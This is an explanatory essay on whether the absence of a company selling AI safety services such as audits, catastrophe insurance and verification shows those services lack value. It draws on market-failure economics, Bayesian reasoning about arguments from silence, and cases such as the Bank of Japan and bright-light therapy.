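# What the absence of a private provider shows about an AI safety proposal

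## What is being argued when someone says that no company sells it?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Many proposals describe a service one organisation would perform for another. In an interpretability audit, outside examiners study a model's internal workings as well as its outputs, hoping to find dangerous tendencies that ordinary testing misses. Insurance against AI catastrophe would cover very large losses caused by an AI system, and an insurer with its own money at stake could offer careful firms lower premiums. A verification service would check from outside whether a developer's or a state's claims about its AI work are true, for example whether a company ran the safety tests it reported.

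People who hear such proposals often ask why, if the service is so useful, no company sells it. Behind the question lies an inference from "no company offers this" to "this is not worth having". Call it the argument from absent provision. In full it needs five premises about markets and one observation:

1. If the service were worthwhile, somebody would notice.
2. Somebody who noticed could build it, with the skills, data, capital and partners that it takes.
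3. The builder could charge for it.
4. The charge would reflect the benefit, so that a service worth more than it costs would also earn more than it costs.
5. No law or regulator would forbid it.
6. No company offers it.

The argument concludes that the service is not worthwhile, which follows if every premise is true. A critic has to identify a false premise, while a supporter has to defend them all, along with the unstated assumption that enough time has passed for somebody to act.

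A real attempt shows how one premise can hold while another fails. In *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, Flo and Rudolf describe a month they spent on a plan to insure companies whose AI products do professional work, starting with law. They spoke to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 possible customers. Several makers of legal AI tools wanted such a policy and would have paid at once, though at least one of them needed it mainly to satisfy a contract. Many other firms had hardly thought about AI risks. The plan stalled on the second premise, because a new insurance business of this kind needs a reinsurer, a larger company that backs its policies, and they found none willing. Finding one normally takes 6 to 24 months, and they had decided to go ahead only if they could do it in clearly less than six. Insurers also set prices using records of past claims, and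 no such records existed for AI lawyers.

The founders dropped the plan but still thought it was a good idea for a more patient team. They had no background in insurance or law, so their failure is weak evidence about what an experienced team could have done. But someone who saw only that nobody sold the product could easily have concluded that it lacked demand.

### Private value and social value

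The word "worthwhile" can refer to a service's private value, which is what a seller can earn from it, or its social value, which is what it is worth to everyone it affects. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs $5 million to perform, that the developer would pay $3 million for it, and that people outside the company would avoid $20 million in harm. An auditor who took the job would lose $2 million, even though everyone together, including the auditor, would be $18 million better off.

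Heller (1999), in *Equilibrium market formation causes missing markets*, describes the general case of a missing market, in which nobody sells a service that would be worth more than it costs. Private parties open a market only when they expect their gains to exceed the cost of setting it up, including administration, gathering information and keeping out people who do not pay. Otherwise no trade takes place. Heller calls this a market failure if trade would still bring a gain to society as a whole.

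The absence of a seller is therefore evidence about whether a company could profit from selling the service. The argument from absent provision reaches a conclusion about social value only by assuming that the price a company could charge reflects the benefit.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit from their innovations after the Second World War. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The share varies a great deal by industry. Makers of patented drugs may keep a large part, while the benefits of better weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, go straight to users. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on investment, so a seller may be able to charge more than two cents for each dollar of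 benefit. The estimate also comes from innovations that somebody brought to market, but it still makes profit look like a poor gauge of the size of a benefit.

Economists have several names for the ways the two values can differ. One is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. If a developer buys a thorough audit and fixes what the auditor finds, people who have never dealt with the developer are safer without paying for it.

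A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep non-payers from using. Analogue radio was a public good because anybody with a set could tune in, and an extra listener took nothing from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives an example in which a radio station would cost 150 and be worth 100 to each of two people, Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by not paying, and the same is true for her, so nobody builds the station. A company would find no customer for it, even though it would be worth 200 to the two of them together and cost 150.

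Sally hopes to listen at Bob's expense, which is free riding, or benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* adds that when the temptation to free ride stops people from producing a good at all, there are no free riders to observe, because there is no good to benefit from.

Whether something is a public good can depend on technology and law. Digital broadcasters can lock out people who do not subscribe, which analogue stations could not do. An auditor who publishes the findings has the same problem as the analogue stations, because anyone can read them without paying. An auditor can charge a client for a confidential report, but the public then loses most of the reassurance that the audit might have given.

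A coordination failure is a situation in which everyone would gain by acting together but nobody gains by acting alone. Bob and Sally's predicament fits this definition, but the term is most useful where people would willingly join in once others had. Two rival developers might each accept a slow and costly audit if the other did too, but refuse to go first, so both would turn down an auditor who approached them separately.

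This reasoning goes back at least to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that some public works greatly benefit a society although "the profit could not repay the expense to any individual". He counted providing them among the duties of government.

### The banknote on the pavement

A well-known joke illustrates the opposite view. An assistant professor of economics is walking with a senior colleague and reaches down for a $100 bill on the pavement. The colleague stops him, saying that if the bill were real, somebody would have picked it up already.

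*Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk* (Olson, 1996) traces the joke to debates about the stock market, where it makes sense. Thousands of traders look for underpriced shares, any one of them can buy, and buying raises the price until the bargain is gone. Olson objected that economists had carried the idea much further. Some held that people affected by an externality will bargain their way to an efficient outcome as long as bargaining takes little time or money. Others extended this to politics, arguing that a truly wasteful policy should give way to a deal that leaves everyone better off. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that every society already does about as well as it can.

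Olson tested that view by comparing rich and poor countries. Incomes per head in the richest countries were more than 20 times those in the poorest. If no large gains go unclaimed, poor countries must be poor because they lack technology, land, capital or skills. He examined differences in each of these and found each too small to explain the gap. To test skills, he compared immigrants in the United States. In the 1980 census, salaried immigrants from Haiti earned an average of $10,900 a year and those from West Germany $21,900, about twice as much. Income per head in West Germany itself was about ten times Haiti's. Even allowing for some selection in who emigrates, differences in skill left most of that gap unexplained.

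The remaining explanation was institutions and policies. Olson argued that people in poor countries take the gains within their reach as fast as anyone else does, but that the largest gains require the cooperation of millions of people, which depends on secure property rights and courts that enforce contracts.

His evidence refutes the general rule that people always collect a gain worth collecting, but because it concerns whole economies, it cannot show whether a particular AI service is one of the uncollected gains. It does suggest asking of any proposal whether a single firm could collect the gain alone or whether many parties would have to act together.

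Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, drew a finer distinction between efficient prices and exploitable markets in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). A price is efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predict which way it will move on average. A market is exploitable if someone whose estimate is more accurate than the market price can profit from it. A market can be both inefficient and inexploitable. In a housing bubble, for example, sceptics may correctly predict that prices will fall but have no practical way to bet against a particular house, so a minority of enthusiasts can keep bidding prices up.

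A system is adequate if it has already taken the cheap opportunities to improve something people care about, such as the number of lives saved per dollar. Yudkowsky's example is a simplified academic world in which researchers compete for citations and funders compete for prestige. Everyone there works hard, but nobody takes on a project that would save many lives if it would bring neither citations nor prestige. A public-spirited researcher would still need a willing funder, and vice versa.

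"If it is such a good idea, start the company and get rich" tests for exploitability, meaning whether someone could profit by selling the service. A safety service can fail that test even if the world handles safety very badly. Yudkowsky also warned against the opposite error of being too quick to conclude that a system is broken. He pointed out that anybody can make up a story about why a system is broken, and that people who scorn hedge funds still cannot double their money in large American shares.

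The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the book, showed what the unrestricted argument leads to. A city full of rich people who love Thai food, with skilled Thai cooks and cheap ingredients, will have a Thai restaurant, and if it doesn't, we should suspect a ban. That reasoning is sound. Applied to public transport, the same reasoning implies that if Americans wanted better transit and would pay for it, some entrepreneur would have built it and grown rich on the tickets. Nobody has, so American cities must already have good transit, or at least the best that is economically viable.

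The two cases differ in ways that are relevant to the premises. Diners receive nearly all the benefit of a meal and pay for it at the table. A new rail line also helps drivers, who get emptier roads without buying a ticket, and its builder needs land and permission from many public bodies.

Hobbhahn uses market evidence more carefully in *The case for AGI safety products*. He argues that in some parts of AI safety, such as monitoring AI agents at work, what paying customers want is close to what would reduce extreme risks, so market feedback there is at least as useful as feedback from traditional research. Hobbhahn has an interest in this claim, because he runs Apollo Research, which builds a monitoring product of this kind. But he also concedes that many parts of safety would gain nothing from having to turn a profit. In those parts, the lack of a seller shows little about a proposal.

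### Is the service really absent?

Anyone explaining why something is absent should first check that it is, as an example from Yudkowsky's own book shows. His wife had winter depression that the standard bright lamps did not relieve. He searched for anyone who had tried far more light and found nothing, so he put up about 130 bulbs at home, which seemed to help. He took the gap in the literature as a sign that medicine offers little reward for such experiments. A reader then pointed out that somebody had already tried the idea and written it up.

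"No company sells it" can also describe four quite different states of affairs.

Sometimes no company sells a service even though buyers want it, as with the legal AI firms that wanted to buy a policy. The obstacle is then on the supply side, so the lack of a seller is weak evidence against the product.

Sometimes no company sells it because nobody would buy it. Several of the firms that Flo and Rudolf interviewed feared damage to their reputation more than a lawsuit, and an insurance payment would not repair that damage. Lack of demand comes closest to showing that a proposal has little value, though only to the customers themselves, and only if they understood the risk.

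Firms may also do the work in-house. The two founders concluded that the largest AI developers mostly do not need outside insurance, because they can absorb ordinary losses themselves and know their own risks better than an insurer would. OpenAI likewise runs its own tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models, and a count of vendors would miss them. In-house work shows that a company values the activity, but it cannot replace a service that is valuable only because the examiner is independent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of those same tests by outsiders.

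Finally, a charity or a state may provide the service. Hobbhahn names Inspect and Docent, two widely useful tools for testing and observing AI systems. Both came from non-profit bodies, but he thinks companies could have built them. A free version can keep sellers away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related suggestion, that once a government supplies a good, private firms lose their reason to invent ways of charging for it.

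As of December 2026, all three of the services described at the start exist in part. EconoFact reports that some insurers sell cover written for AI while others exclude AI losses. Cover for a catastrophe remains scarce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI checking its models.

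## How much should the absence of a seller change one's mind?

If someone searches properly and finds that no company sells a service, that should usually lower their opinion of the idea. The size of the drop depends on how often good ideas of that kind go unsold. We can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule's simplest form uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 30 percent chance is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

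Let G stand for "the idea is good", in the sense that the service's social value exceeds its cost. Let B stand for "the idea is bad", and A for "no company offers it". P(G) is the probability of G before anyone looks at the market, and P(G | A) is the probability of G once A is known. Then:

P(G | A) / P(B | A) = [P(G) / P(B)] × [P(A | G) / P(A | B)]

The left side gives the odds after the search, and the first bracket gives the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an absence if the idea is good divided by its probability if the idea is bad. A ratio below one lowers the odds that the idea is good, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

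Suppose an idea has a 30 percent chance of being good on its merits alone, and 95 percent of bad ideas find no seller. All figures here are invented. In a market that works well, perhaps only 10 percent of good ideas find no seller. The likelihood ratio is then 0.10 divided by 0.95, or about 0.11, and the absence of a seller lowers the idea's chance of being good from 30 percent to about 4 percent. In a market that works badly, 90 percent of good ideas might find no seller. The ratio is then about 0.95, and the chance falls only to 29 percent.

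It may be easier to picture 1,000 such ideas, 300 of them good and 700 bad.

| Share of good ideas that go unsold | Good ideas unsold | Bad ideas unsold | Chance that an unsold idea is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 665 | 4% |
| 50% | 150 | 665 | 18% |
| 90% | 270 | 665 | 29% |
| 95% | 285 | 665 | 30% |

The 50 percent row also covers someone who thinks they are equally likely to be in either market. Their answer is 18 percent, slightly above the midpoint between 4 and 29, because absences are more common in the badly working market. Finding one therefore raises the chance that they are in that market from 50 to 57 percent.

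In the bottom row, good and bad ideas go unsold equally often, so the absence of a seller is not evidence either way and the chance stays at 30 percent. A supporter who shows that a market fails can therefore bring the chance back to 30 percent, but no higher. Raising it further takes evidence about the idea itself, such as the results of a trial or a record of accidents it would have prevented. The obstacle that kept the service off the market would have kept a useless one off too, though someone who has found a convincing reason why nobody sells a service may mistake it for a reason to want the service.

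The absence of a seller counts in favour of a proposal only if bad versions sell more easily than good ones. This could be true of audits if developers prefer examiners who find nothing. Suppose an audit has a 30 percent chance of being strict, and that strict audits go unsold 90 percent of the time and lax ones 60 percent. Learning that nobody sells the audit would then raise the chance that it is strict to 39 percent. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that buyers do prefer the bad version.

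The same figures show that a seller's presence is weaker evidence in a market that works badly. In the market that works well, 270 good ideas and 35 bad ones find sellers, so an idea on sale has an 89 percent chance of being good. In the market that works badly, only 30 good ideas and the same 35 bad ones find sellers, so the chance falls to 46 percent. Anyone who dismisses a missing seller as uninformative should therefore be cautious about treating a new seller as proof that the idea was right.

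### How long has anyone had to act?

A service that nobody has sold for ten years looks worse than one that nobody has sold for ten weeks. We can quantify the difference with a simple model. Suppose a profitable idea attracts a seller at a steady rate of r per year, so the chance of a seller appearing in any very short period is r times the length of that period. If we divide t years into n short periods, the chance that nobody appears in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rt.

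If r is 0.5, the average wait for a seller is two years. The chance that a profitable idea still has no seller is 61 percent after one year and 8 percent after five. In the example above, the idea's chance of being good falls from 30 percent to 21 percent after one year and to 4 percent after five, if the chance that a bad idea has no seller stays at 95 percent.

Good ideas that earn little money attract sellers much more slowly. At a rate of 0.02 per year, 90 percent of them still have no seller after five years. Someone who thinks rates of 0.5 and 0.02 are equally likely for good ideas would give the idea an 18 percent chance of being good after five years without a seller, and 16 percent after ten. Almost every good idea that makes money quickly would have found a seller within five years, so further waiting reveals little about the rest. A long absence is therefore good evidence that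 a service is unprofitable, but its supporters may never have denied that.

It is harder to decide when to start the clock, especially for a new technology. The clock should start only once the method works, the parts are affordable, customers exist and the law allows the sale. A seller then needs time to prepare. Even the most determined founder would have needed months to find a reinsurer for Flo and Rudolf's policy, and those months should not count against the policy. The rate can also jump when a new law or a large lawsuit creates customers. Someone who counts from the first article that proposed a service may get five years when the service has had possible customers for only one. With r at 0.5, they would put the chance of seeing no seller at 8 percent instead of 61 percent.

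### Arguments from silence

Philosophers have long studied the broader type of argument that this one belongs to. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher who studies how people rely on one another for knowledge, gave an everyday example in a 2022 article for the Illinois Times. When he told a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen sharply over two decades, the friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. Goldberg thinks such reasoning is often sound. A fan who fears that their team will trade its star player can take comfort from a lack of news, since reporters would cover the trade at once, but they give much less coverage to a gradual fall in poverty.

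Goldberg develops the point in academic work including *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). On his account, the inference is reliable when five conditions hold: a source exists that would report the fact, it covers such matters reliably, it has had enough time, it has reported nothing, and the listener would have received any report. For a missing service, the source is the set of companies able to offer it. The condition of reliable coverage is usually the weakest, because companies pick up the ideas that make money. The last condition fails more often than people expect, since someone who has never worked in an industry may not know what it sells.

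Logic textbooks list "nobody has shown that it is true, so it is false" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), argued that it is often reasonable and that Bayes' rule shows when. A drug is probably safe if fifty careful trials have found no side effects, but a single careless trial would show little. People in their experiments judged such arguments roughly as the rule recommends, finding them more convincing when there was more evidence and when the conclusion was already plausible. The argument is strongest where the record is complete. If a station is missing from a train's timetable, the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. Markets don't offer every worthwhile service, so the absence of a seller is weaker evidence that a service isn't worthwhile.

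In a 2009 paper, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" and found it false as a general rule. If finding a fossil midway between two species would support the claim that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against that claim, though perhaps only very slightly, because very few animals leave fossils. Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose net lets small fish slip through. The catch will contain only large fish however many small ones are in the lake, so it is no evidence about the small ones. Someone who judges safety proposals by what companies sell has a similar problem, because they will see only the ideas that make money.

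### Can outsiders tell when an institution is failing?

All these accounts require an estimate of how often good ideas go unsold, and there are no statistics on this for a new service. So people instead judge whether the relevant institution, such as a market, a profession or a central bank, would have acted on a good idea.

Some advise against trusting that judgement. The software developer Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Inadequate Equilibria*, made the majority view his default on most issues, since the average person who did so would be right more often. Others add that disagreement looks the same from both sides. If you conclude that the experts have poor standards because they disagree with you, they can conclude the same about you. Yudkowsky calls this attitude "modest epistemology". Its version of the argument from absent provision is what he calls "Chesterton's Absence of a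 Fence": if a fence here were a good idea, somebody would already have built it. (The writer G. K. Chesterton had advised people not to remove a fence until they knew why it was there.)

Yudkowsky argues that deference should depend on incentives. He defers completely to the market on how the shares of large companies will move relative to one another over the next few months, because traders compete to correct any error, but he saw no comparable pressure on the Bank of Japan to correct its errors.

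In early 2013 Yudkowsky wrote in a draft that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know, and pointed to other possible causes of the slump, such as an ageing population, the small share of women in work and heavy regulation. Yudkowsky was relying on economists who wrote blogs, particularly Scott Sumner, rather than on his own analysis. He argued that nothing would have forced the Bank to correct a mistake: its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and an investor who spotted the error could not profit from it because share prices already took it into account. He would not have been surprised if the Bank were competent, or very surprised if it were not.

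That is a likelihood ratio close to one. The Bank's sticking to its policy was hardly evidence for or against the policy, so the case against it had to rest on the economists' arguments.

Less than a month later the Bank, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that inflation-adjusted growth rose to 2.3 percent from a falling trend. He treated this as confirmation that Japan had been giving up trillions of dollars.

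Years later a critic checked the official figures and posted the results on an internet forum. Real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the slump after the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, and the critic could see no clear change of trend after that. Unemployment fell, but the new policy had no obvious effect on it. Inflation stayed below the Bank's 2 percent target until 2022, except for a brief jump in April 2014 that almost certainly came from a rise in sales tax. The critic concluded that the data showed no trillion-dollar rescue, but did not think that printing money had been a mistake.

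Sumner replied that the policy had raised real output but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He cited the rise in Japanese shares and the fall in unemployment to well below its level in an earlier boom, and thought the critic had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Another reader suggested that the Bank had never tried the policy Yudkowsky wanted, since inflation had hardly risen. The critic answered that if the old policy had cost trillions, even a partial correction should have had a visible effect.

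Others defended the book by saying that the story only illustrates a point about incentives, and that the point holds without the story. The critic replied with the good point that Yudkowsky had presumably chosen the clearest case he could remember of knowing better than the experts, so an error in it is evidence about how often he does know better.

A graph of past growth cannot show what would have happened under the old policy, so economists have tried to estimate that directly. Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024) reports research by several Bank of Japan economists, who found that the stimulus raised output by as much as 1.8 percent on average between April 2013 and early 2024. They also found that without it, prices could have been falling from 2016 until about 2022. The Bank's full review put the effect on output at between 1.3 and 1.8 percent,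 according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). For an economy of around $5 trillion, that is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or about $0.7 trillion to $1 trillion over the eleven years.

These would be large gains, though smaller than the book implies, and the Bank was assessing its own policy. Bloomberg notes that the Bank's past studies have generally judged its conduct favourably, and Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) reports complaints that the review had not properly analysed the side effects. Outside estimates vary, and according to some, the programme did little beyond raising share prices. In *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, the Bank's deputy governor, Himino (2025), said that the economy had recovered and deflation had ended in the 2010s but that the Bank had missed its inflation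 target. He attributed the long stagnation to several causes, including a burst financial bubble, a banking crisis and, as Yudkowsky's friend had suggested, an ageing population.

On this evidence, Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction in which policy should move, but he overestimated the gain and then misread the result as proof. He could infer from the Bank's incentives that a mistake could persist, but not how much the mistake cost. Similarly, someone can be right that no company could profit from a safety service and still be just as wrong about what the service is worth.

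### The lamps that went on sale

The book's other main example, the 130 bulbs that Yudkowsky put up to treat his wife's winter depression, has since been tested in the laboratory and on the market. He spent about $600 on the bulbs after a light box had failed to help her but a winter trip to Chile had worked. By his account, her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

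His search had missed earlier work. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* described in 2011 how researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm had designed brightly lit rooms for experiments, and how others later used such rooms for treatment. In a randomised trial, *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, 13 of the 24 people treated improved by at least half, compared with none of the 24 in the control group. Treatment sessions in a light room are not the same as living under 130 bulbs, but there was more relevant work than his search had suggested. Goldberg's last condition failed because the reports existed but had not reached the listener.

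A later trial came closer to what Yudkowsky had done. In it, 62 people either spent six hours a day in a very bright room at home or sat at a standard light box for 30 minutes, according to *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, a review of treatments for depression. Both groups improved by similar amounts, so very bright rooms seem to work about as well on average as the usual treatment. A comparison of averages cannot show whether they help people for whom the box has failed, which was the original hope. *Patients' Experience of Winter Depression and Light Room Treatment* also acknowledges that light therapy as a whole remains disputed. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025) have since planned a trial of a lamp that fills a room with parallel rays, like sunlight, in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*.

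Meanwhile, enthusiasts built their own very bright home lighting. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people seek money for projects, lists at least nine online posts on the subject from 2016 to 2023. In one from 2019, the writer called for somebody to start a company, guessed that a good product could sell for $400 to $1,200, and knew of only one rival, an artificial skylight costing upwards of $30,000. Another enthusiast had considered founding such a company a few years earlier and decided against it.

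In early 2025, a start-up called Brighter finally offered a lamp of 50,000 lumens, a measure of total light output. Its month-long crowdfunding campaign had a goal of $15,000 and raised $418,154 from 399 backers, according to BackerKit's *Experience daylight at the flick of a switch* (2025). By 2026 Brighter was selling a 60,000-lumen version, about 75 times as bright as an ordinary bulb.

About ten years had passed since the first bulbs went up. In the waiting-time model with r at 0.5, a profitable idea has less than a 1 percent chance of going unsold for that long, so anyone who used that rate in 2024 would have dismissed the lamp just before it found customers. Either sellers arrive much more slowly in this kind of market, or the lamp became profitable well after the first bulbs went up. According to the 2019 post, the parts had only recently become cheap enough. The campaign shows that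 399 people would pledge about $1,000 each, which is evidence of private value but not that the lamp treats depression.

Yudkowsky did not have to settle any of this before buying his bulbs. If the couple valued relief from the illness at $20,000, a 4 percent chance of success was worth $800, more than the bulbs cost. When a test is that cheap, even a strong argument from the absence of a seller is a poor reason not to run it. The argument is a better reason not to try proposals that would take years and millions of dollars.

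### When to trust one's own diagnosis

In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted the book's distinction between competitive markets and institutions with bad incentives. Aaronson, a careful and sympathetic reader, also repeated the Bank of Japan story as fact, though checking the growth figures would have called it into question.

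Aaronson's main objection was that Yudkowsky looks for elaborate causes where a simple one will do. He wrote that in about two thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, the cause was one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. That can explain why something is missing when a single office has to approve it, but not why dozens of companies, each free to act alone, have all failed to offer it.

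His own field, theoretical computer science, suggests that openness is no guarantee either. An outsider can win credit there by solving a well-known problem, without expensive equipment or anyone's permission. But people outside the field invented Bitcoin and quantum computing, even though theorists had laid some of the foundations for both.

To guard against explanations that come too easily, Yudkowsky proposes working out what else would be true if the explanation were right. His example is an intravenous food for infants that American regulators had not approved, though it was safer than the standard one. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy it from a hospital in Boston. That is evidence against the cynical explanation that babies went without it because parents do not care very much about newborns, since few parents would then have gone to any trouble to get it. The same check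 works on a missing product. If the product has no seller because of an obstacle to supply, and not a lack of demand, we should expect to find would-be customers improvising, as people did with light bulbs for years before they could buy the lamp.

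## Why might nobody sell something worth having?

The main causes of a missing market leave different signs, so Yudkowsky's check can help tell them apart. All dollar figures in the examples are invented.

### Free riding

Suppose 1,000 companies that use AI agents would each gain $50,000 from a suite of safety tests that costs $5 million to write. The total benefit is $50 million, so a seller would have to capture 10 percent of it to break even. But tests are easy to copy, and companies can learn from one another's published results. A seller might therefore capture only 5 percent of the benefit and lose $2.5 million.

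The companies could instead pool their money, paying $5,000 each. But a company gains from its own payment only if that payment determines whether the suite gets written. Paying makes sense only if the chance of that is more than 10 percent, and with 1,000 contributors it is usually far smaller. An organiser could make every payment decisive by promising to start work only if all 1,000 companies pay, but then a single refusal or lost email would end the project.

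One very large user can change the result. If one company would gain $6 million from the suite, it will pay for the whole thing, and the other 999 can use it for nothing. Mancur Olson made this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A handful of huge companies develop the most advanced AI models, so free riding is a poor explanation for the lack of a safety tool that would mainly benefit them. It is a much better explanation when the benefit is spread across billions of people who each gain a little, as it often is with published safety research.

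If free riding is the cause, companies should readily use the service once somebody else pays for it. Sellers should also do well with versions they can withhold from people who do not pay, such as confidential test results. The wide use of Inspect and Docent, free tools from non-profit bodies, fits the first prediction. But Hobbhahn's view that companies could have built them suggests that free riding could have been overcome in their case. If hardly anyone downloads a free tool, that would point to a lack of demand instead.

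### Firms that could never pay for the harm

Suppose a developer has $1 trillion in assets and its models could cause a loss of $5 trillion. A safety programme that cut the chance of that loss by half a percentage point would be worth 0.005 × $5 trillion, or $25 billion, to society. It would be worth only 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, to the developer's owners, because they can lose no more than the company has. If the programme costs $10 billion, the owners will turn it down, and anybody who tries to sell it will fail.

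Shavell (1986) analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* with a mathematical model of accidents. A party is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full what a court ordered it to pay, so the problem appears only when the harm is larger than the party's assets. The same developer still has a strong financial reason to prevent a $1 billion accident for which it would be liable, and it may be a good customer for services that prevent such accidents.

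Whether a developer would buy a safety programme can depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence can give a judgment-proof party a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the programme cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Under strict liability, the owners still face the remaining 0.5 percent risk, so the programme saves them $5 billion, as before. Under negligence, if the courts count the programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. It therefore avoids the full 1 percent risk of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer would buy a programme costing $8 billion under negligence but not under strict liability.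 This works only if judges can tell what reasonable care is for a technology that changes every few months, and the developer still gains nothing from doing more than reasonable care requires.

The problem bears on a current dispute in Washington. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued in September 2026 that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI developers. Europe has also chosen liability, and from 9 December its strict product liability rules will cover standalone software. Either approach may work well for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, but neither does much about a loss five times the developer's assets. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wants companies to remain liable when they fail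 to take reasonable care, but he rejects the claim that liability is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei on this point and agrees, because "the incentives do not line up".

The calculation assumes that a company cares only about money. But limited liability does not protect executives from dying in a catastrophe, so the true incentive is probably greater than $5 billion. How much greater is hard to say, because it depends on how seriously a few people take the danger.

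If judgment-proofness keeps a service off the market, we would expect companies to buy protection against losses they could afford and neglect larger ones. We would also expect richer companies to take more care than poorer ones in the same business, and some companies to move dangerous work into subsidiaries with few assets. Demand for the service should rise when a law makes companies hold more assets or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines both remedies.

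### Discoveries that anyone can copy

The development economists Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik described another obstacle in *Economic Development as Self-Discovery* (2003). Nobody knows in advance which goods a poor country can produce at a profit, so someone has to find out by trying. An entrepreneur who fails bears the whole loss, while one who succeeds soon has imitators, who compete away much of the profit without having paid for the experiment. A patent seldom helps, because the product itself is usually old and the discovery is that people can make it profitably in a new place.

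Bangladesh's garment industry grew roughly this way. In 1979 a company called Desh sent 130 workers to South Korea to train with the conglomerate Daewoo. During the 1980s 115 of them left Desh, many to start their own export firms. Garments became the country's largest export, and most of the gain went to people other than Desh's owners.

A new safety service may face the same difficulty. Suppose a start-up would have to spend $10 million to find out whether developers will pay for a new kind of audit, and there is a one in four chance that they will. Success would bring total gains of $60 million to the start-up, its imitators and their customers, so the attempt is worth $15 million on average, more than it costs. But if the start-up would keep only $20 million of the gains, the attempt is worth an average of $5 million to it, less than the $10 million cost, so it won't try.

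*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several advantages of entering a market late. A late entrant can free ride on the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the regulations are clearer. The paper mentions these advantages because an AI developer that does not need to be first has less reason to cut corners on safety. The same advantages give firms a reason to delay selling a new kind of audit or insurance, since each would rather another firm sold it first.

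A market held back in this way should stay empty for a long time, then fill quickly with imitators after the first success. A single subsidised trial should also be enough to open it, because once somebody has shown that developers will pay for an audit, nobody has to show it again. The free-rider problem, by contrast, returns with each new test suite, so funding one suite does not solve it. Failed attempts also help others. By publishing an account of their insurance plan, Flo and Rudolf gave later founders a month of research for free.

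### Permission

Some services need the consent of a person or government that has reasons to withhold it. For example, outside examiners cannot study the internal workings of a closed model unless its developer, who is also the most likely customer, gives them access.

Suppose 200 outsiders, such as corporate clients and investors, would each pay $100,000 for an honest audit of an AI developer, and the audit costs $5 million. The auditor could offer the developer its entire $15 million profit in exchange for access. But the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the auditor will find something embarrassing, which would cost it $300 million in sales. That expected loss of $30 million is more than the auditor can offer, so the developer refuses. Most of the lost sales would go to its rivals, so the world would lose much less than the developer.

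A developer that put the chance of an embarrassing finding at 4 percent would expect to lose only $12 million, and would accept an audit. A refusal is therefore some evidence about what the developer thinks an auditor would find. Hidden information can also keep sellers away. An insurer, for example, may fear adverse selection, where the customers who know they are the worst risks are the most eager to buy.

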